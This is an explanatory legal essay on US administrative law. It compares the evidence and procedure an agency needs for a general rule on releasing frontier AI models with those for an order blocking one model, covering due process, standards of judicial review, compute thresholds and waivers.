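# Evidence for Licensing a Single AI Model Compared with Evidence for a General AI Rule

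## What is the difference between a general rule and a decision about one model?

A US government agency that wants to keep dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) models away from the public can write a rule for every company that develops such models, or it can make a decision about one model from one company. US law treats these as different kinds of act, even when they stop the same model. The agency needs different evidence for each and usually has to follow a different procedure to get it.

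Suppose a general rule, Rule R, bans the release of any model above a stated capability unless it passes a stated test. The capability might be finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, and the test might check whether the model's safeguards stop a stranger from using it that way. Suppose also that a decision about one model, Order O, bans the release of Model M, or, in a milder version, bans its release without a stated safeguard. R names nobody and would bind even a company founded ten years from now, whereas O binds only the developer, the company that trained M and wants to release it.

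### Rules, orders and licenses

The vocabulary comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets default procedures for federal agencies. Section 551, as reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is an agency's final disposition of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing." Adjudication is the process by which an agency arrives at an order, so it covers much more than trials. A license is any permit, certificate, approval, registration or other form of permission, and licensing includes granting, refusing, suspending, withdrawing or conditioning one.

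If Congress required a permit to release powerful models, both versions of O would be licensing decisions, and therefore adjudications. The Justice Department also treated licensing as adjudication soon after the Act passed. The Attorney General's 1947 manual, in its chapter *Fundamental Concepts*, lists radio broadcasting licenses and airman certificates among the subjects of adjudication, alongside claims for benefits and proceedings against unfair trade practices. The manual "remains the principal guide" to the Act, according to *Administrative Procedure Act* from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure.

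Because the definition of a rule includes the words "or particular," an agency can make a rule for a single company. The manual counts it as rulemaking when the Securities and Exchange Commission approves one corporation's reorganization or the Federal Power Commission sets future rates for one named utility. The manual concedes that the definitions overlap, since the word "approval" appears in the definitions of both a rule and a license. For doubtful cases, it advises looking at the purposes of the statute and at what the agency has to weigh under it. If O is issued under a permit scheme, it is fairly safely an order. If an official with some broader power forbade M's release, a government lawyer could argue that O is a rule with one addressee, and the answer would depend on the statute that gave the official the power.

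In ordinary legal usage, though, "rule" means a general rule like R, and the reasons for having two procedures fit that usage. According to the manual, rulemaking is about future policy, and people mostly argue over what conclusions to draw from the facts. Adjudication is about past and present rights, and people often argue over the facts themselves. O doesn't quite fit this scheme, because it depends on what one product did in testing but is also a forecast of what people would do with M once they had it.

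### Two tax cases from Denver

The distinction is older than the APA. It comes from the Constitution's guarantee that government will not take a person's property without due process of law, and from two cases about property taxes in Denver.

In the first case, Denver had paved Eighth Avenue and wanted the owners of the adjoining lots to pay for it. The city's charter let the board of public works divide the cost among the lots, and required the city council to hear any written complaint owners filed within thirty days. In January 1900 a group of owners filed a complaint with many objections, including that the contractor had not finished the work and that their individual lots had not gained as much value as the city planned to charge. The council then met in a special session without telling them and confirmed the charges without hearing anybody. Colorado law did not let the owners raise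 their objections later in court.

In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), Justice Moody wrote for the Supreme Court that the city had denied the owners due process by letting them object only in writing. They had a right to a hearing where they could support their case "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal." The tax was void. But the same opinion allowed the city to make the earlier decision to pave the street without hearing from any landowners, when it had not yet charged anyone.

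The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Londoner* seven years later in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*. Two state boards had ordered a 40 percent increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, and a company that owned real estate there sued because it had been given no opportunity to be heard. Holmes assumed this was true and granted that the increase could be unjust to an owner whose property was already valued at its full worth, but the company still lost. He reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it, and they are protected by their power over those who make it. The state could have reached the same result by doubling the tax rate, and no one would have demanded a personal hearing.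 *Londoner* was different because it concerned a small number of owners who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds."

R resembles the 40 percent increase and O resembles the paving charge. M's developer can say things about M that no other company could say for it. How much of a hearing the developer can demand, and whether the hearing must come before the block, depend on later weighing its interest against the risk of error and the government's needs.

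Perhaps only a handful of developers would fall under R when it took effect, and one of them might argue that R is a bundle of orders because so few firms are affected. Holmes mentioned both the small number of owners and the individual grounds on which they were affected, without settling how much each counted. Later law has relied more on the grounds. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court considered a federal decision on what one railroad owes another for using its rolling stock. Two dissenting justices thought the decision could be devastating for a particular line. *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), a D.C. Circuit case, recounts that the majority still classed the proceeding as rulemaking, because the decision applied to all the carriers and the agency had used its factual inferences to make a general judgment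 for the future. By that reasoning, R is a rule however few companies it covers. The argument for calling it an order would be stronger if the agency had drawn the threshold around one company's product.

### Facts about models and facts about M

Individual grounds matter mainly because of the kind of fact in dispute. Kenneth Culp Davis, a law professor, named two kinds in a 1942 article. Adjudicative facts concern the parties: "who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent." They also include facts about a party's property and business, and therefore about its products. Legislative facts are general facts about the world that help someone decide what the law or policy should be.

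The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* adopt both terms and give Davis's reason for treating the two differently. When a dispute is over facts about a party, fairness requires that the party be able to answer the material against it with rebuttal evidence, cross-examination and argument. Nobody is entitled to this when the dispute is over a general proposition, which judges may investigate as freely as they investigate the law.

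The label "legislative" fits poorly, since courts and agencies use such facts all the time. In *The Role of Non-Adjudicative Facts in Judicial Decisionmaking*, Dyk (2023) prefers to call such facts "non-adjudicative" when judges use them, and gives the classic example. In 1908 Louis Brandeis, then in private practice, filed a 113-page brief defending an Oregon law that limited women's working hours. The brief quoted more than ninety reports on the harm that long hours did to working women in the United States and Europe. The Supreme Court relied on these reports although they had nothing to do with the particular employer in the case.

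Two cases involving the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show why the difference matters. In one, the FTC accused the Cinderella Career College and Finishing Schools of falsely advertising that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. In the other, it was considering a rule on television advertising aimed at young children. Whether the school's courses qualified students for that job is an adjudicative fact, while whether young children understand the purpose of a commercial is a legislative fact. In both cases, the FTC's chairman had spoken publicly about the subject before the agency decided, and the other side objected. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, threw out the order against the school because a disinterested observer might conclude that the chairman had to some degree prejudged the case. The court refused to apply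 that test to the advertising rule and said it would disqualify a rulemaker only on a clear and convincing showing of "an unalterably closed mind."

For AI, this means that an official who had given speeches on the danger of models that find software flaws could still help write R. But if that official had also told a reporter that M is dangerous, they might well have to stay out of a formal proceeding on O.

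R would rest on general facts, such as how much models above the threshold help an attacker and how often the prescribed test misses a dangerous one. O would rest on the results of particular evaluations of M (structured tests of what it can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards), along with who ran them and whether the developer has since repaired the weakness. But O needs general facts too. Suppose M finds forty unknown flaws in a week of testing. That result is specific to M, but the claim that a model able to find forty is too dangerous to release is general, and if no rule like R exists, the agency has to establish it in the proceeding on M.

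A trial can also suit some general facts. In a 1973 letter that the D.C. Circuit quotes, Antonin Scalia, then chairman of ACUS, described factual issues in rulemaking that concern no particular party but are so narrow, and so important to the outcome, that cross-examination is worthwhile. One such issue might be whether the test in R gives the same result when run twice.

### Persuading the agency, and surviving in court

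If the evidence on M is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. That burden is the duty to persuade the agency, and it may lie with the developer or with the officials who want M blocked. The standard of proof sets how strong that side's case must be. A common standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which requires showing that a proposition is more likely true than not. Both the burden and the standard apply to the proceeding inside the agency. How closely a court checks the result afterward is a separate question, and judges check the facts more loosely than many newcomers expect.

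Congress listed the grounds on which a court may set agency action aside in section 706 of the APA, which stands in title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*. One ground is that a finding lacks "substantial evidence." It applies where a statute provides for a hearing and the court reviews the record of that hearing. The phrase sounds demanding and is not. Substantial evidence is more than a scintilla, and enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate, as the Supreme Court put it in the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). An expert witness there had declined to hand over the private survey data behind her testimony, and the Court held that her refusal did not automatically keep the testimony from counting. (Drug law uses the same two words for a different and much stricter requirement about clinical investigations.)

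Suppose one team of evaluators reports that M can break into a bank's network, another team reports that it cannot, and the agency believes the first. A judge who finds the second team more convincing must still uphold the agency's finding if a reasonable person could have sided with the first. If the agency had believed the second team, the same judge might have had to uphold that finding too.

The Supreme Court applied the test again in March 2026 in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, an asylum case, holding unanimously that appeals courts must use substantial-evidence review when they consider whether the facts in a case amount to persecution. Justice Jackson relied on an earlier decision that requires the applicant to show that no reasonable factfinder could have failed to find the necessary fear of persecution, as Dallas (2026) reported in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration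 dispute*. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) describes the ruling as a forerunner of still more deferential immigration decisions later that term. Those cases arose under immigration statutes, so they do not set the standard for AI, but they illustrate how much discretion the test leaves to an agency.

A court can also set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." This ground applies to a general rule, and to a decision about one model whether or not there was a formal hearing. The court asks whether the agency considered what mattered and gave a reasoned explanation tied to its record. An agency with plenty of evidence can still fail this test, for example by departing abruptly from its own precedents without explanation.

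Scalia (1984), writing as a D.C. Circuit judge in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors*, rejected litigants' long-held assumption that substantial-evidence review is stricter on facts than arbitrary-or-capricious review. The case is useful for comparing a general rule with a decision about one applicant because it involved both. Citicorp, a bank holding company, had asked the Federal Reserve Board for permission to offer data processing services through a subsidiary, and had also asked it to amend the general regulation to allow the same activities. A hearing officer took evidence on both requests in one formal hearing, and more than sixty companies and individuals sent written comments on the proposed rule. The Board approved Citicorp's application in July 1982 and changed the regulation for all bank holding companies in August. A trade association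 of data processing firms challenged both decisions, and the parties disagreed about which test applied to each.

Scalia concluded that the tests are "one and the same" when applied to factual support. A finding of fact is arbitrary if it rests on evidence too thin for a reasonable person to accept. If the tests differed, the Board would need more proof to let one company into data processing than to let in the whole industry, which would be backward.

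On this view, the tests differ in where the judge may look for the evidence. After a formal hearing, the support must lie in the closed record of that hearing. Otherwise the judge looks at whatever the agency had before it when it acted, and here Scalia drew a further distinction that matters a good deal for O. In rulemaking, the agency must have published at least the most critical factual material, so that outsiders could try to refute it. That duty comes from the public's right to take part in making rules, and it does not apply to an informal decision about one party. The record of such a decision may include crucial material that the party never saw. As far as this part of the APA goes, an agency that blocked M informally could therefore rely on a test report it had never shown to the developer, though it could not base R on a secret report of the same importance. Due process or another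 statute might still entitle the developer to see the test report.

*Data Processing* is one appeals court's decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court had earlier described the grounds in section 706 as "separate standards," in a 1974 case about the Interstate Commerce Commission. The two positions are compatible. Scalia agreed that the grounds are cumulative, so an action can pass one and fail another, and he treated them as equal only in how much evidence a finding needs. Congress can also require more in a particular statute, and another appeals court had read the Consumer Product Safety Act as calling for closer scrutiny of the agency's rules.

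| | Rule R | Order O after a formal hearing | Order O without a formal hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of fact | Mainly legislative: what models of this kind can do, how well the test works | Mainly adjudicative: what M did, how M's safeguards held | The same as after a formal hearing |
| Procedure | Public notice and written comment | Evidence, rebuttal and any cross-examination needed for full disclosure of the facts | Whatever due process and the particular statute require |
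| Record | Material before the agency, with the most critical facts open to public comment | The closed record of the hearing | Material before the agency, possibly including some the developer never saw |
| Reviewing test for facts | Arbitrary-and-capricious | Substantial-evidence | Arbitrary-and-capricious |

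## What must the record behind a general AI rule show?

To defend Rule R in court, the agency has to show why models of a certain kind need controlling and why the line and the test it chose suit those models. It doesn't have to show that Model M is dangerous, or even mention M. Most of the material in the record comes from notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure in section 553 of the APA. The agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with its reasons.

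### From proposal to final rule

The agency begins with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under section 553, as published by the National Archives, the notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. An agency can skip publication if it names everyone the rule covers and makes sure they know of it, but it can't name everyone R covers because R also binds future developers.

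The disclosure duty that Scalia mentioned in *Data Processing* comes from the courts, since section 553 does not mention scientific studies. The main case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), where the D.C. Circuit faulted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for setting emission limits for new cement plants without giving manufacturers timely access to the details of its tests. For R, the agency would have to publish the evaluations that persuaded it such models are dangerous, and whatever it knows about how often the prescribed test is wrong.

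Some of that material would be awkward to publish, since a full report on how a model broke into a network also shows readers how to do it. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to disclose passages it had blacked out of staff studies, because the agency had relied on those studies. An agency writing R could try to withhold the working exploits and publish the methods and results. Its chances in court would probably depend on whether outsiders could still find mistakes in the findings that mattered. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote separately that the disclosure duty has no basis in the text of the APA. The Supreme Court has never settled the point, so developers can't be sure the duty will last in its present form.

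Anyone may then send in "written data, views, or arguments." The agency must consider them, and courts have long read this to mean that it must answer the significant ones, roughly those that would justify changing the rule if they were correct. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FDA rule against a whitefish processor, partly because the agency had not done this. The rule set heating and salting requirements for smoked fish of every species, to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that so much heat would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. The FDA did not answer them, and it had not disclosed the research behind the rule either.

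R would attract similar objections. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download might comment that R's test of safeguards is meaningless for its products because users can remove the safeguards. The agency would have to answer the comment. It could reply that such models should therefore fail the test, or write a different test for them.

The final rule comes with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, which in practice can run to hundreds of pages. The rule normally takes effect at least thirty days after publication. An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds good cause, for example because delay would be contrary to the public interest. The agency then has to defend the rule without the evidence and corrections that comments would have supplied.

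### When the reasons are good enough

The leading case on an agency's reasons is about seat belts. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to phase in restraints that work without any effort by the occupant, either airbags or automatic seat belts. It expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent, mostly of a type that owners could detach and leave detached. The department's safety agency decided that the requirement would cost about a billion dollars for an uncertain gain, and repealed it.

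In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags instead, and all nine justices faulted it for not discussing that option. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because it had not addressed how they differ from ordinary belts. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while a detachable automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it, so a driver who does nothing stays protected.

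Justice White's opinion lists four ways a rule can fail. The agency may have relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider. It may have "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem." Its explanation may contradict the evidence the agency had, or may be so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it. The agency must also have given the explanation itself when it acted, and government lawyers cannot supply a better one in court.

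White accepted that the data will often leave a question open and that an agency may then use its judgment, though it cannot justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty." *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) is the best guide to how little data can be enough. The FCC had loosened its limits on how many newspapers and broadcast stations one company may own in a local market, predicting from poor data that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. An advocacy group had submitted studies suggesting that earlier loosening had done harm, and an appeals court struck down the changes. The Supreme Court unanimously reinstated them. The FCC had repeatedly asked for evidence, considered the little it received, and explained why it read the studies differently. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that the APA imposes no general duty on agencies to conduct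 or commission their own empirical studies.

Three years later the EPA lost despite having far more data. It had imposed a plan on 23 states whose industry sends ozone-forming pollution downwind. It chose the controls by calculating how much each level of spending would reduce that pollution across all those states together. Commenters warned that the calculation might not hold if some states dropped out. Litigation then removed twelve of them, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions at issue. The EPA answered with a clause stating that the plan would continue for whichever states remained. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices put the plan on hold, finding that the EPA had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why the same controls would still make sense for fewer states. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that commenters had raised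 the objection clearly and thought the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states.

*Ohio* was an emergency ruling on who would probably win, so it is weaker authority than the other two. But read with *Prometheus*, it suggests that an agency writing R should worry less about thin data than about giving an irrelevant answer to a precise objection. Suppose the agency calculates R's benefits by assuming that R will cover every powerful model Americans can use, and a commenter objects that foreign models will remain available for download. The agency may well be right to go ahead, but it has to explain why R is worth having even though it won't cover those models.

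### What the agency can leave unproved

The agency can support R with tests on a sample of models, past incidents, expert opinion and trends. It does not have to prove that a particular model would cause harm, because it is making a judgment about a class and is allowed to predict. In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on new combinations of a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community, although the evidence on whether joint ownership reduced the diversity of views was inconclusive. The Court reasoned that complete factual support for a prediction was neither possible nor required. The FCC later repealed this ban as part of the changes at issue in *Prometheus*. The Court accepted thin evidence for the ban and, four decades later, for its repeal, so a future administration could probably repeal R on a record no stronger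 than the one that supported it.

Congress can demand more in a particular statute. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, a plurality of the Supreme Court read the workplace safety law as requiring the Labor Department to find a significant risk before cutting the permitted exposure to benzene from ten parts per million to one. Even that finding concerned exposure in workplaces generally, not in any one factory.

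Developers also have no general right to cross-examine the agency's experts. Section 553 lets the agency decide whether to allow oral presentations, and trial-type procedure applies only when another statute requires the rule to be made on the record after a hearing. The agency may offer more procedure than the law requires, but since *Vermont Yankee* (1978) courts generally cannot order it to. A developer that thinks an evaluation is wrong has to explain why in writing, preferably with its own data.

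Collecting even class-wide evidence takes time. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in a policy that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. California's frontier AI law, the subject of their paper, responds by requiring developers to disclose their practices and report incidents. A federal agency could use such reports in the record for R. They would be especially valuable for showing whether the line in the rule follows the risk, since records about a class tend to be weakest on that question.

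### A line at 10^26 operations

Suppose the agency sets R's threshold by computation, so that no developer may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the model passes R's test of safeguards. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition. The number comes from the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

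If Congress enacted that definition, nobody could challenge the number as arbitrary under the APA, which governs agencies and not Congress. The example therefore needs a statute that instead tells the agency to cover models that pose a catastrophic risk and lets it set the threshold.

Computation is a reasonable choice because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. California's law uses the same number and counting method. It also requires an annual review of the definition. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must weigh in that review: whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it.

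On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The bill's broad way of counting operations would not bring these models under the bill, because the company's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. Kaplan also thought that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever running a training job above 10^26 operations.

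The most likely challenger is a company just above the threshold. Suppose Company A has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its competitor, Company B, has used 8 × 10^25 to train a model that is better at breaking into computers. R stops A from releasing its model until the model passes the test, but lets B sell its own. In its comment on the proposed rule, A quotes Kaplan, attaches test results for both models, and proposes other thresholds. If the agency issues R anyway, A sues, arguing that the agency ignored an obvious alternative and gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it.

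The strength of this argument depends on numbers that the agency should have collected. In the following invented example, the agency has tested sixty recent models and found that fifteen can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help.

| Line | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | 12 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
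| More than 10^25 operations | 32 | 14 | 18 | 1 |

With these results, the higher line misses 40 percent of the dangerous models. The agency could respond that it doesn't have to address a whole problem at once. In *Personal Watercraft Industry Association v. Department of Commerce* (1995), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on jet skis in a marine sanctuary off California even though the limits didn't cover other boats, and the court has often refused to second-guess exactly where an agency draws a numerical line. But the government had reasons to think jet skis were a particular threat to the sanctuary. If B's model is more dangerous than A's, the agency can't give that kind of reason for stopping A. It would have to argue from the whole class that, because nine of the twelve models above 10^26 are dangerous, compared with six of the forty-eight below, a developer's use of that much computation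 is still a good reason to require a test.

It could also argue that the line still covers the models that matter most. The company's wording refers only to "most" of the Claude models, and in a comment on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov reads it as consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. But that argument could soon fail. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since would produce an equally good model with about 10^26. If he is right, a model that R covered when it was trained would have an equally capable successor right at the line, and R applies only above it.

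The argument from simplicity is also somewhat weaker than it was. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people tend to overestimate the computation behind the company's models. If so, outsiders are less able to check this number than the argument assumes, and the agency would need to explain how it would verify what developers report.

A sensible agency would consider redrawing the line in response to A's comment. It could move the line to 10^25 operations, which Anthropic has urged for large developers since June 2026. That would cover fourteen of the fifteen dangerous models in the invented sample but also require testing eighteen harmless ones, which may be worthwhile if the test is cheap. The agency could instead base the line on spending. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* covers anyone who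 spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Spending captures some of the research that a count of operations in one model leaves out, but it is a rough guide to what the model can do.

The agency might also consider pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it, along with other measurements, to set limits for themselves. Lower loss is better, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.902 for its o3 model. Yet o3 scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan also worried that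 a developer could make its loss look worse while barely harming the finished product.

A direct measure of capability would fit the danger best, but nobody can apply it until the model exists. The agency could combine it with the threshold by testing the capability of every model above 10^25 and banning only those that show the dangerous capability and then fail the safeguards test. In my invented sample, this would clear the eighteen harmless models after one test, if the test is accurate.

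The agency can make such a change in the final rule only if the proposal gave fair warning of it. Courts ask whether the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court treated this as a question of whether the change was reasonably foreseeable. If the notice had asked for comments on thresholds between 10^25 and 10^26 and on capability tests, the agency could adopt either. If it had mentioned only 10^26, a company at 5 × 10^25 would have had little reason to comment, and the agency would be safer publishing a second notice.

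The July text of the U.S. House bill would make this sort of repair harder. It requires the responsible Commerce Department official to set the computing threshold at the level most likely to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. But the official may only raise the threshold, and Kaplan's evidence is a reason to lower it. Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

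If the agency had issued R in October 2026, A could not normally use Kaplan's December statement to attack the original decision, because the statement would not be in the record. A would have to petition for an amendment, as section 553 allows anyone to do. Courts are reluctant to overturn a refusal to amend a rule, but the D.C. Circuit did so in *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987). A university study had found that devices worn by show horses injured them, and the Agriculture Department had not adequately explained why it would keep its existing rules on such devices. An agency that had justified 10^26 on the ground that no frontier model could be trained with less would be in a similar position if it refused to amend R after Kaplan's statement.

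A might welcome any of these victories, since striking R down frees A's model along with B's. Someone who wants B's model tested would prefer the court to send R back for better reasons but leave it in force meanwhile, which courts sometimes do.

### Letting a model out of the rule

If R lets a developer above the threshold request a waiver because its model lacks the dangerous capability, the agency can better answer comments about harmless models. It does not have to anticipate every special case in the rulemaking record, because it has promised to consider them when they arise.

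In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency's freedom to govern by general rules was closely tied to having a procedure for considering exemptions. A Chicago station limited to daytime broadcasting had asked to broadcast at night too, arguing that its directional antenna would avoid the interference the FCC's rule was meant to prevent. The court sent the case back because the FCC had not given adequate reasons for refusing. An exemption is still hard to get, and when the FCC refused again with a better explanation, the court upheld the refusal in 1972.

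A waiver provision lets the record for R stay general by moving some of the evidence into a separate record. A developer that wants an exception submits its own test results, and the agency responds with an order about that one model. The developer of a model covered by R has to justify releasing it, whereas without R the agency might have had to justify blocking it.

Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *ALLTEL Corp. v. FCC* (1988), a waiver provision can't justify a threshold that makes no sense. A waiver could also exempt only a harmless model above 10^26, not bring B's dangerous model below it under the rule. For that, the agency would need the power to cover a named model, and it would need evidence about B's model in particular to use that power.

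The rule should also state what an applicant must show to get a waiver. In *Northeast Cellular Telephone Co. v. FCC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit overturned a waiver because the FCC had not explained what made the case special or what standard it was applying. Without such a standard, A could complain that the agency had excused a competitor on grounds it never offered to A. If the agency excused most of the models just above the line, its waiver files would be good evidence for a petition to move the line.

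## When must a developer be heard before its model is blocked?

If an agency blocks Model M without a formal hearing, the APA allows it to rely on a test report that the developer never saw. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process may forbid this. The guarantee protects a person's liberty and property, and courts treat companies as persons for this purpose.

The developer has a constitutional right to a hearing only if it can show that Order O takes away liberty or property that the Constitution protects. If it can, a court decides how much of a hearing the developer should have had and whether the hearing should have come before the block. A developer with no protected interest has no such right, even if the agency was badly wrong about M. It can still sue under the APA, and it keeps any hearing rights that Congress wrote into the licensing statute.

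### What the developer stands to lose

The leading case on when a benefit counts as property is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). Wisconsin State University at Oshkosh hired David Roth to teach for one academic year, then declined to rehire him without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution required neither. To have a property interest in the job, Roth needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it," not just a desire for it, and that claim had to come from something like a statute or a contract. His contract ended on a fixed date, and no state law promised him another.

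On the same day, in *Perry v. Sindermann*, the Court held that a teacher who had spent ten years in the Texas state college system should have a chance to prove his claim that his college had an unwritten tenure system. The Court reasoned that a shared understanding can also create an entitlement.

Suppose Congress requires a permit to release a powerful model and tells the agency to grant one when it thinks the public interest favors release. A developer that has never held a permit for M is in Roth's position. Even if it spent a billion dollars on training, it did so hoping for a permit that the agency was free to refuse. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court repeated that a benefit is not a protected entitlement if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion.

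The developer has a stronger claim to be heard if the statute requires the agency to give a permit to every model that passes certain tests, and its model has passed them. Some appeals courts have recognized a property interest in cases like that. The Supreme Court has been more cautious. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), it noted that it had never held that applicants for a benefit, as distinct from people already receiving it, have a protected claim.

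If developers are instead free to release their models until an official stops them, O takes away something the developer already had. The developer owns M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and may already have signed contracts with customers.

The closest precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), from the D.C. Circuit. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around Navy training airspace. After the purchase closed, President Obama cited national security and ordered the company to sell them. The court held that Ralls had acquired full property rights under state law, and that the risk of a later veto did not weaken their protection. It rejected the government's argument that Ralls had no protected property because it had bought the projects without seeking clearance,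 knowing that the President might undo the deal.

By the same reasoning, M's developer doesn't lose its property in M just because a statute lets an official intervene later. The comparison is imperfect because Ralls had to give up its projects, while a developer barred from releasing M keeps the weights and can still use the model internally.

A developer has its strongest claim when the agency withdraws a permit for a model already on sale. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended the driver's license of an uninsured clergyman after a child rode a bicycle into his car. The Supreme Court held that once a state has issued a license, the holder may depend on it for a living, and the state can't take it away without due process. Georgia had given the clergyman a hearing but refused to consider whether he was at fault. That was not good enough, because the purpose of the suspension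 was to make sure he could pay if he was liable. An agency that withdrew M's permit would similarly have to let the developer contest whatever made M dangerous in the agency's view, and not only whether the paperwork was in order. (Section 558(c) of the APA may give a license holder separate rights to notice.)

A developer can also argue that blocking its model deprives it of liberty. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a local police chief had posted a woman's name in liquor stores as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell or give her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing. A person who claims damage to their reputation must also have lost some legal right or status, so lawyers call this the "stigma-plus" doctrine.

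The D.C. Circuit applied the stigma-plus test on August 18, 2026, in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*. The department had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies." The listing hurt Hesai's reputation and automatically shut it out of certain government contracts and forms of financial assistance. Together, these effects amounted to a loss of liberty. Nine days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on *Hesai* in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). It said the standard example of the "plus" is the right to be considered for government contracts on the same terms as everyone else.

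Whether the developer can make a stigma-plus claim therefore depends partly on the wording of O. If the agency announces only that M failed a test, the developer probably can't. If the agency calls the developer a threat to national security and also bars it from something it was free to do before, the developer probably can, even if it never had a permit.

### How much of a hearing, and when

Once there is a protected interest, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had decided that George Eldridge was no longer disabled and stopped his Social Security benefits. They had told him their reasons beforehand and let him see his file and reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing in person before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

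- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Eldridge lost. His benefits did not depend on financial need, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the Court had required a hearing before payments stopped. The decision about whether he was disabled rested mostly on doctors' written reports, and a hearing with witnesses would have added little to them. If he won a later hearing, the government would pay him the benefits he had missed.

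M's developer is in some ways worse off than Eldridge. If it wins after six months, the government generally won't compensate it for lost sales, and by then a competitor may have released something better. The evidence is also less standardized than a medical report, since two teams of evaluators can easily get different results from the same model. But much of the evidence is in writing, which favors a written reply over a trial.

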